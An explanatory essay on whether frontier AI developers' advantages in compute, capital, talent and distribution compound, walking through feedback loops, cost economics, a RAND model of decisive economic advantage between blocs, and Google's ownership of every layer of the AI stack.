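# Compute, capital and distribution in AI leadership: do the advantages compound?

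## What the layers are and what compounding means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build such models. The best known in late 2026 are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Each depends on computing power, money, skilled people and access to users. Analysts often picture these resources as layers of a "full stack", with chips and data centres at the bottom and products and users at the top. Many argue that an advantage in one layer produces advantages in the others, so that a lead grows by itself. Others reply that imitation, diminishing returns and changes in technology erode leads. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "compounding" means.

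### The four layers

Compute is the computing power available to train, test and run AI models. Researchers count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology scholar Jai Vipra recount that AI researchers identified "scaling laws" that predict how performance rises with training compute, and that leading labs responded by raising the training compute of frontier models about fourfold a year over 15 years. This layer includes chip supply and energy. Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips, though Google designs its own, the TPU. Chips also need a site with power, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes the value of such a site to its grid connection, permits and equipment rather than its land.

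A company can use a lot of compute without owning it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Yet OpenAI, which rents its compute, may have had slightly more available at the end of 2025 than Google's own AI lab, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, though the estimates have wide margins of error. Google's lab gets only part of the company's compute because Google also rents its chips to outsiders and runs other AI applications on them.

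Capital is the money a developer can spend, whether from profits, investors or lenders. It contributes to a model indirectly, by letting a company buy chips and hire people before it has the revenue to pay for them. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion that investors then lent for the programme.

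Talent means the researchers and engineers who can build frontier models. They get more out of a given amount of compute by developing better algorithms and software, which do the same work on fewer chips. Their expertise takes years to acquire, so higher pay does little to increase the supply in the short run.

Distribution is an established way of reaching users, such as a popular app, an operating system, a cloud service or a sales force. It brings in usage and revenue, and a company that lacks its own can pay to use another company's. Anthropic, for example, sells partly through cloud companies, which take a cut. According to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, but 66 cents after partner fees and marketing.

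Data has no layer of its own because developers get it through the other four. Anyone can collect public web text, at least where websites permit it. Licences and expert labelling require capital. Synthetic data, which models generate for other models to learn from, requires compute. Distribution gives developers records of how people use their products.

The layers differ greatly in cost. In 2025, compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses, according to Epoch AI, and roughly 60% at two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, over part of that year. Staff made up 23% of expenses at Z.ai and 15% at MiniMax.

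### Needing a layer, keeping others out, pulling away

Writers on AI competition tend to conflate three claims: that a frontier developer needs all the layers, that the layers keep newcomers out, and that they widen the leader's advantage.

Every developer needs the layers, so the need itself does little to show who will lead. We can infer more from a barrier to entry, but it protects every company already in the market, and several of them can trade places for years. Money alone may also be enough to overcome the barrier. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three of a widely used leaderboard within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how open the market was to anyone willing to spend enough.

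A leader's advantage compounds only if it grows relative to its rivals. Suppose a leader has 100,000 chips and a rival has 50,000, and both double their stock every year. After three years they have 800,000 and 400,000. The gap is eight times as wide, but the leader still has twice as many chips as the rival, so its relative advantage hasn't changed. That advantage can even shrink while the leader grows quickly, if a rival grows faster. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At those rates, if the faster-growing company started with half its rival's spending, it would catch up in about two and a half years.

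### The loops, link by link

A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which having more of something leads to still more of it. The central loop in the AI debate involves revenue. Users pay the developer, who spends the money on compute to build a better model, which attracts more users.

Every one of those links can fail. Users may bring in little revenue if rivals with near-identical products undercut one another, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra reported that prices barely covered running costs. Revenue may not turn into compute in time. Anthropic attributes its recent gains to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a developer has to commit before it knows what demand will be. Developers often have to pay for the capacity they contract for whether or not they use it, so they can lose money if demand falls short. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts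 Anthropic's compute commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. More compute may also bring smaller and smaller improvements. And a better model may not hold its users if rivals copy it, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include rival labs distilling its models.

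In a second loop, users leave data about what worked, the developer trains on it, and the improved model draws more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but do not consider user data the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data adds sufficiently less than the one before. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) finds that the loop tips a market towards one winner only when learning from users is faster than the data's loss of value.

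Customers also learn from experience. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a firm that builds an application on a developer's model and gets better at adapting that model with practice. This experience makes it cheaper for the firm to stay with the developer than to switch. This is lock-in, a switching cost that keeps users with a supplier even when a rival is better or cheaper. The more the experience carries over to a competitor's model, the weaker the lock-in.

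Talent and compute reinforce each other. Researchers want to run large experiments alongside other strong researchers, and labs use access to chips to recruit them. The people they attract get more out of the chips. But employees can break this loop by leaving and taking their knowledge with them. Newcomers pay a premium to hire from the leaders, which raises the cost of entry but also spreads the leaders' methods.

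Size can also lower the cost of capital, but cheap credit goes with earnings and low debt more than with size. According to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*, five-year insurance against default in July 2026 cost between 57 and 78 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta, and 203 for the more indebted Oracle. A year earlier, it had cost only 4 basis points more for Oracle than for Alphabet, so a company can lose cheap credit within a year by borrowing to keep up.

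A smaller developer can also borrow on another company's credit. When investors financed TPUs for Anthropic, they accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of debt that the chip company Broadcom had agreed to support, but asked for 8.5% on $4.5 billion without that support. Epoch AI points out that some of that difference reflects the order of repayment. Broadcom profits when developers deploy more TPUs, so it has a reason to narrow the gap in interest rates between large and small borrowers.

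Korinek and Vipra add one more loop, in which a lab with better models uses them to build the next generation faster than its rivals can.

### Korinek and Vipra on costs

The economic case for concentration rests on the structure of costs, which Korinek and Vipra divide into three kinds. Training a general model is a large fixed cost. The compute alone for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Adapting the model to a particular field, such as medicine or law, is a smaller fixed cost for each field. Running the model for a user is a low variable cost. High fixed costs and low variable costs produce economies of scale, so the average cost per unit falls as output rises. Because the models are general, there are also economies of scope. One company can serve programmers, travellers and hospitals with a single trained model for less than separate companies would spend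 if each trained its own.

The worry is that the AI market will tip toward one or a few firms, as many digital platform markets did. In those markets a first mover attracted many rivals, all of them lost money for years, and then one or a few survived and collected monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data loops and user inertia, and they examine whether each applies to AI. Economies of scale and user inertia are at least as strong in AI as in platforms. Network effects are weak, since a ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger joins. But AI's fixed costs are rising far faster than platforms' ever did, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. The market is also growing, and they do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than fixed costs.

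Successive versions of one paper show how hard it is to predict when the market will concentrate. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found a strong tendency towards concentration at a time when no other model matched OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models that outscored the original GPT-4, and the revised paper opened by describing fierce competition. The 2025 journal version still warned that the market may tend towards concentration and natural monopolies. I think these findings are compatible, since stronger forces can outweigh such a tendency for years, but this means that the cost structure alone cannot determine who wins.

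Their other concern is vertical integration, in which one company owns several successive layers. An integrated company can deny rivals chips or customers. It can also charge less, because no separate supplier adds a markup. Contracts can achieve some of this without a merger. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* describes. Integration is not always an advantage. In the model by Xu and colleagues, it ties the application to the in-house model even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt, and it reliably helps only where learning on the in-house model is strong.

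### Two developers with the same training bill

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion to train a model. The larger developer's model handles 10 billion tasks over its life, and the smaller developer's handles 1 billion. The average cost per task is the training cost divided by the number of tasks, plus the cost of running one task. Training therefore adds 10 cents to the larger developer's average cost per task and $1 to the smaller developer's.

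| Running cost per task | Larger developer's average cost | Smaller developer's average cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $0.12 | $1.02 | 8.5 |
| $1.00 | $1.10 | $2.00 | 1.8 |
| $5.00 | $5.10 | $6.00 | 1.2 |

The gap is 90 cents in every row, but whether the smaller developer can close it depends on how much the task costs to run. If a task costs 2 cents, no saving on running costs could make up 90 cents. An 18% saving would be enough on a task that costs $5, and a clever engineering team might find one.

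Actual running costs have spanned much of this range. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $4 billion running its models, against $6 billion of revenue, while GPT-5 was its flagship from August to December 2025. Anthropic's serving costs in the first half of 2026 were $2.38 billion on revenue of $16.29 billion, or 15%. OpenAI's figure includes free users and Anthropic's does not, but adding them at Tom's Hardware's highest estimate raises Anthropic's share only to about 19%. On these numbers, the scale argument was stronger in 2026 than its critics had reason to expect a year earlier.

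The example also assumes that users don't switch. If 4.5 billion tasks moved from the larger developer to the smaller, each would handle 5.5 billion at about 20 cents per task, including the 2-cent running cost, and the larger developer would lose its cost advantage. The evidence on switching is mixed. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models, Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models gain users within weeks and that many apps use several models at once. Even there, customers sent about 80% of their traffic to closed models in mid-2025, although these cost $1.86 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) and open models cost $0.23, according to figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Better quality may explain part of the closed models' share, so that share doesn't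 measure lock-in alone.

Large businesses rarely leave a supplier. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed provider within a year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. But OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% to 27% between 2023 and 2025, as Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Companies kept their old supplier and added another. A leader in a market growing this quickly can therefore keep nearly all its customers and still lose its lead.

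Newer models also replace older ones. If the 10 billion tasks represent two years of use, each priced at 50 cents and costing 2 cents to run, the larger developer earns $4.8 billion over its running costs and has $3.8 billion left after training. If a better model displaces its own after four months, it has handled a sixth of the tasks, earned $0.8 billion and failed to recover the training bill. The smaller developer does worse still, so short model lifetimes raise the barrier to entry. But they also leave the leader without the surplus meant to pay for its next advance, and each release gives rivals a chance to win its users. GPT-5 followed this pattern, bringing in about $2 billion over its running costs in four months, against some $5 billion that OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before its release. Anthropic's position looks more comfortable but no more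 secure, since models less than six months old at the end of September 2026 brought in over 80% of its revenue for that quarter, a disclosure that OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* cites as a reason to count part of the research budget as a running cost.

### Why the scarcest layer decides

The layers are complements, meaning each is worth more when combined with the others. A developer with enough chips for ten large experiments but only enough researchers to design three will run three. Zhang and Zhang assume a milder version of this for compute and data. They set the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily one input replaces another, at about 0.83. A value below 1 means that plenty of one input makes up poorly for a lack of the other. If the two inputs have equal weight and doubling both doubles the output (Zhang and Zhang assume it more than doubles), ten times the compute with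 the same data gives about 2.8 times the output, compared with ten times if data also grows tenfold.

An advantage in a plentiful layer is therefore worth little, and whoever controls the scarce layer can set terms for the others. Money can usually relieve a shortage in another layer, but slowly. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, but still told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". The largest cloud companies were also not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though they were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

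The scarcest input can change over time, however. By December 2026 lenders had grown wary of data-centre projects. The extra yield they demanded on bonds for these projects had risen by a median of 118 basis points in three months, compared with 18 for the major cloud companies, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. For companies without large profits, capital may be replacing chips as the main constraint.

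### Four questions for any lead

To judge whether a lead compounds, one has to identify which layer was scarce at the time, since strength in any other layer explains little. It also matters which loop operated, and whether all its links held or only the first one or two. One has to measure the margin as a ratio, by the same metric at two dates, because otherwise a leader that is merely growing will look like one that is pulling away. If the lead ended, the cause matters as much as the date, because a rival's imitation, a new technology, a supplier's change of mind and the leader's own debts each break a different link.

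## A formal model of when a lead compounds

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written by Tobias Sytsma for the American policy research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower competing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can. It works out how strong a feedback loop has to be for the leader to gain ground faster than the follower can catch up by imitation, which few writers on feedback loops specify. The study deals with economic blocs rather than companies, but it is unusually explicit about which forces widen a lead and which close it.

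### The dispute over decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. The answer depends largely on how closely the runner-up follows. Bostrom tabulated earlier technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and space flight, and found gaps of a few months to a few years between the leader and the next project, according to the chapter summary in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. A gap of that length matters more the faster AI improves. Bostrom argued that a project that began improving rapidly just after the leader did could still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

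Nuclear weapons may be a poor guide to AI. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that a country without nuclear weapons has no slightly worse version to fall back on, whereas a country two years behind in AI has a slightly worse AI. In a guest note to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano added that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He also expected a small group to sell or lease its technology rather than hoard it, because a technology is worth more when people use it more widely.

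Sytsma also cites the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of all others during the industrial era could have conquered them. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage, and leads that long are common. Kokotajlo expected the lead to grow because the leading project could use everyone's published ideas while keeping its own secret, and a company keeps secrets better than a whole economy does.

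Kokotajlo later withdrew that last step, having confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and each doubles its stock every year, the gap in ideas also doubles every year, but the follower stays exactly one year behind. If most new ideas are public, both projects speed up together and the delay gets shorter. A leader responsible for only a small share of all progress therefore tends to lose its time lead as progress accelerates. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage.

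Sytsma focuses on income rather than conquest. A "decisive economic advantage" exists when the leader's advantage widens by itself and no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. It doesn't imply military power or any wish to dominate. The formal model uses a weaker definition, in which the gaps between the blocs keep growing after the leader's initial head start ends.

### Three gaps and how they change

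Sytsma tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: Δx in the quality of their technology, Δz in deployment (how much AI labour each puts to work) and Δh in hardware capacity. Each gap is a difference between logarithms, so it measures a ratio. A gap of 0 means parity, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower. A growing gap means the lead is compounding.

The gaps change each year as follows:

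Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·(Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller)

Change in Δz = ξ + λz·Δz + ρ·Δx − τ·(Δz − Δh, if this is above zero)

Change in Δh = ψ + λh·Δh + μ·Δy

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if imitation closes it, positive if better AI helps the leader improve AI faster | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
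| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning by doing: how much a deployment lead adds to the technology lead | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a technology lead adds to the deployment lead | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much an income lead adds to the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

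The gap in income per person, Δy, equals α·Δκ + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz), where Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If capital adjusts immediately and costs the same in both blocs, Δκ and Δy both equal Δx + Δz.

### When hardware is plentiful

Once the head starts are over and the leader has all the hardware it wants, only technology and deployment still affect each other. If the technology gap is held at 1, it adds ρ to the deployment gap each year, while the deployment gap loses a fraction −λz of itself and so settles at ρ/(−λz). By the same reasoning, a deployment gap of that size can sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λx·λz).

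If this last number is below 1, a trip round the loop returns less than went in, and the gaps close. If it is above 1, every trip makes them larger. When λx and λz are both negative, the gaps therefore close only if

λx·λz > β·ρ

The product of the two decay rates has to exceed the product of the two cross-effects.

The standard method gives the same answer. If both gaps grow at a common rate g, then (g − λx)(g − λz) = βρ. Both solutions for g are negative only if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz exceeds βρ. When λx is positive and λz is negative, their product is negative, so the condition fails even if the cross-effects are tiny. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion.

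In Appendix A, Sytsma extends the analysis to capital that adjusts slowly. This adds one more solution for the growth rate, −δ(1 − α), where δ is the yearly depreciation of capital. It is always negative, and with 10% depreciation it is −0.07. The condition on technology and deployment doesn't change, so slow investment delays the income gap but can't stop a technology gap that is already compounding.

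In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, leads fade quickly (λx and λz are both −0.25) and the cross-effects are weak (β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1). The product of the decay rates, 0.0625, exceeds the product of the cross-effects, 0.005, so the gaps close. In the "development flywheel" scenario, leads fade almost as quickly, at −0.2 each, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The cross-effects then multiply to 0.81 and the decay rates to 0.04, so the gaps widen even though the leader's technology continually leaks to the follower.

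### When hardware is scarce

A leader that wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run learns nothing from the unmet demand. Hardware then takes the place of deployment in the technology equation, and the income gap becomes Δx + Δh if capital adjusts quickly. A hardware lead also raises income, which pays for more hardware, so it decays at the rate λh + μ instead of λh. The loop now runs from technology to income to hardware and back to technology. With both decay rates negative, the gaps close if

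λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ

In the scenario Sytsma calls the "stable gap", whether the gaps grow or close depends on whether hardware is scarce. All three gaps decay at −0.15, while β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the cross-effects multiply to 0.08, which is more than the decay product of 0.0225, so the gaps would grow. With scarce hardware, the cross-effects come to 0.010, which is less than the decay figure of 0.015, so the gaps close. The result changes because the leader can no longer turn a better model directly into more use, at a rate of 0.4, and must first buy hardware out of income, at a rate of 0.05.

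Solving the equations for g shows how fast each gap eventually grows or shrinks.

| Scenario | Yearly growth, plentiful hardware | Yearly growth, scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −18% | −22% |
| Stable gap | +13% | −2% |
| Development flywheel | +70% | +15% |

The "stable" gap shrinks by 2% a year and takes about 30 years to halve, so it looks permanent over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates.

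The flywheel keeps growing when hardware is scarce, but far more slowly. Scarcity is the relevant case here because a deployment gap growing at 70% a year would soon outgrow the hardware gap. From then on, the leader's growth depends on how fast it turns income into hardware, a process Sytsma calls the hardware-reinvestment loop. A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader but also protects it, because the follower faces the same shortage with less income to spend on hardware.

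### What the simulations found

To see how often leads compound, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain parameter at random from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and capital adjusted either fast or slowly, which gave eight combinations with 500 runs each. Each run covered 20 years. The largest possible head start, a rate of 1 for 24 months, makes the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's before any feedback.

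Sytsma counted how many runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio in 20 years.

| Head start | Gaps closing, fast capital | Gaps closing, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
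| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start produced more hundredfold gaps, but the share of gaps that were closing stayed at about a fifth. The feedbacks determine whether a gap widens or narrows, and the head start only sets its initial size.

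In the remaining 28% of runs, the gaps were growing but had not reached the hundredfold mark. The leader's income after 20 years averaged only about 30% higher than the follower's. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages too, which stretches the term, because a follower that far behind still has plenty of options.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, Sytsma's marker for an intelligence explosion. The hardware-reinvestment loop drove another 80, and the pure development flywheel drove two. Sytsma's newsletter post on the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one, though some runs with an explosion took only three years.

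These counts depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the draws, or about 2,500 runs, were explosive from the start. Nearly four fifths of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so, in which technology tended to spread to the follower. For someone who rules out an intelligence explosion, the relevant figure is therefore 5%, not the 40% to 60% that the newsletter post reports for all runs together.

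The pure flywheel was rare for a different reason. Deployment usually reached hardware limits before the income gap became extreme. The flywheel's inequality is easy to satisfy, since cross-effects at the middle of their ranges multiply to 0.25, while the decay rates multiply to at most 0.108. Within these ranges, learning from users almost never produced a hundredfold gap unless the leader could also pay for new capacity.

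### Intervening early or late

Sytsma then let the follower respond. In the main test, the response began when the leader's income reached five times the follower's and lasted for the rest of the run. "Full-stack denial" stands for measures such as restricting the leader's chip supply and its ability to build infrastructure. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" stands for technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its medium version cuts ρ by 20% and β by 10%, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both responses, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

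| Response at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, with explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, no explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

A response that failed to prevent the hundredfold gap could still delay it. Strong denial delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Earlier responses worked better against explosions, and strong denial then prevented the gap about a quarter of the time.

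Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. The runs with an explosion support this better than the runs without one. In the latter, strong denial avoided three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial at the same fivefold trigger, and strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points. These percentages also come from only about 80 runs.

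Denial often fails to prevent explosions, partly because even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06. Since 88% of the positive range lies above that, the technology gap keeps compounding in most of these runs. A larger reduction would have worked more often, though nobody knows whether a real policy could achieve it. The model also omits any harm the follower's policies might do to the follower, so a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income can restrict the rival's chip supply for years without suffering retaliation or losing trade.

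### How much weight the numbers can bear

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, so the leader can expand its effective workforce without running short of people. In Appendix B, Sytsma relaxes this assumption by scaling deployment's contribution by a factor between zero and one, which weakens the feedback through deployment. The factor is small while AI does little of the work and approaches one as AI takes over. In the stable-gap scenario with plentiful hardware, the cross-effects multiply to 0.08. If the factor cut that product to a quarter, it would be 0.02, just below the decay product of 0.0225, and the gaps would close. The assumption of full replacement therefore matters most early on, when people still do most of the work and a lead would have to begin.

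The model also holds its parameters constant for 20 years, so a growing gap keeps growing unless hardware becomes scarce or plentiful. In practice, a follower that falls further behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, fewer leads would start to compound, and those that did would level off at a large but finite size. This makes the most extreme income gaps in the simulations the least believable part of the results. Compounding could also strengthen over time, for instance if more capable systems learned more from each use, which would raise β.

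Some of the ranges have better evidence behind them than others. Sytsma bases the decay of technology leads on how fast research loses its value (around 15% a year), the decay of deployment leads on the spread of smartphones, and the decay of hardware leads on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly current spending on cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a percent of world output, to a wartime effort of 10%. But β and ρ, on which the flywheel depends, have no empirical basis, so Sytsma lets them vary from 0 to 1. For the upper limit of λx, Sytsma multiplies estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research by two assumed fractions.

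Changing less contentious choices made little difference to Sytsma's result. Counting fiftyfold gaps instead of hundredfold ones added about one percentage point, and lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the result by less than that. The range of λx matters far more, as the 5% figure shows.

Sytsma also draws each parameter independently, although some are probably correlated. A developer with many users may learn a great deal from them, but it also exposes more of its model's outputs to rivals that want to train on them. A high β would then tend to come with faster imitation, and many of the runs that combine strong learning with slow imitation would describe unlikely situations.

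For these reasons, the share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap measures how much of the chosen parameter space leads to such a gap, not how probable the gap is. Turning the share into a probability would require evidence about how likely each part of that space is, and there is hardly any for the most important parameters.

### From blocs to companies

Companies differ from blocs in ways that mostly favour the follower. They hire from one another, buy from the same suppliers and study each other's products, so technology should spread faster between them. If rivals halve a technology gap every six months, λx is about −1.39, far outside Sytsma's range, where the fastest decay takes over two years to halve a gap. Using this figure in the stable-gap scenario raises the decay product from 0.0225 to about 0.21. This exceeds the cross-effects of 0.08, so the gaps close even with plentiful hardware.

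A company's spending on hardware also depends less on its income than the model assumes. Sytsma's follower invests less because it earns less, but a company can build with investors' money, as Anthropic did with its $50 billion programme, or rent chips from a competitor. This lets a company with little income keep up with one that earns more, as long as its backers stay confident. Relying on outside money can also hurt a leader, because lenders may withdraw for reasons unrelated to its technology.

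A two-player model also leaves out a third company that could overtake both, customers who split their spending among several suppliers, and a chipmaker that gains from keeping many buyers in business.

The structure of the condition generalizes better than the numbers do. Because the cross-effects multiply, one weak effect can stop a loop even when the others are strong. If a developer learns almost nothing from its users, β is close to zero, and even very rapid growth in use won't make its technology lead compound through this loop. When chips are scarce, how fast customers adopt a better model matters less than how fast the developer can turn revenue or credit into working hardware, relative to how fast its rivals catch up.

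## Google: one company that owns every layer

Google is the company that most closely fits the compounding argument. It designs AI chips, owns more AI compute than anyone else, earns large advertising profits and reaches billions of people through its own products. If each layer strengthened the others as much as the argument implies, Google would have taken a clear lead years ago. Instead, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the first hugely popular chatbot, and in mid-2026 informed observers still placed Google behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute.

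### What Google holds at each layer

In 2013 Jeff Dean, now chief scientist of Google DeepMind, calculated that Google would need twice as many computers if 100 million people used a new speech-recognition model for a few minutes a day, as he recalls in Hindustan Times' *Google Is Using Nvidia’s Playbook to Build a Rival AI Chip Business*. The company decided to build specialised hardware instead, and in 2015 it introduced the tensor processing unit, or TPU. The first version could only run trained models. Later versions could also train them, in clusters that grew from hundreds of chips to thousands, according to Business Standard. The eighth generation has one design for training models and another for running them.

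Google's quarter of the world's AI compute came to about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that closer to four million were in operation, since chips take time to install. Comparing TPUs with Nvidia's chips is also inexact, because H100-equivalents are based on peak arithmetic speed and don't account for differences in memory and software.

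Advertising pays for most of this. It brought in $82 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). In 2025 the company generated $164.7 billion in cash from its operations, spent $91.4 billion on capital projects and had $73.3 billion left, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026).

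That surplus has since disappeared. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). In the third quarter, this spending exceeded cash from operations by $9.1 billion. Even Google now depends partly on outside investors to keep building at this pace. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of shares that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

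Google reaches users through Search, YouTube, the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. AI Mode, a conversational form of Search, had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google has also long reached people on other companies' devices by paying for default placement, a practice that is the subject of an American antitrust case. It has deals for Gemini with the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio, which is offering more than 500 million customers an 18-month free trial, and with Apple, which is basing its next generation of models on Gemini technology.

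### What owning the chip saves

Google avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin when it uses TPUs, but it has to share some of the gain with Broadcom, which co-designs the chips, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Google also still buys Nvidia's chips.

Chips are also only part of Alphabet's infrastructure spending. About 60% goes on servers and 40% on data centres and networking, so if TPUs made every server 30% cheaper, the total would fall by 18%.

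Google can save more by designing chips and models together. A chip for general sale contains circuits that some customers never use, whereas Google can leave out whatever its models don't need. Google is reportedly developing a chip called Frozen v2 around the structure of Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026) says the chip is expected to deliver six to ten times the performance per watt of Google's current chips, with the first installations in 2028. The risk is that models change faster than chips, so a chip that closely fits today's Gemini may not fit its successor. Google kept earlier TPUs flexible because its engineers couldn't predict which kinds of model would win.

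High utilisation also saves money, because an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one. A company that runs searches, recommends videos, trains models and serves cloud customers has many ways to keep its chips busy. Alphabet reduced the cost of serving a unit of Gemini output by 78% during 2025. It attributed the fall to better-optimised models, greater efficiency and higher utilisation, but didn't say how much each contributed. Developers that rent their chips have also cut costs steeply. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the major American labs reduce the cost of a given level of AI capability tenfold each year. The two figures measure different things, but a company clearly doesn't need to own its chips to cut costs by 78%.

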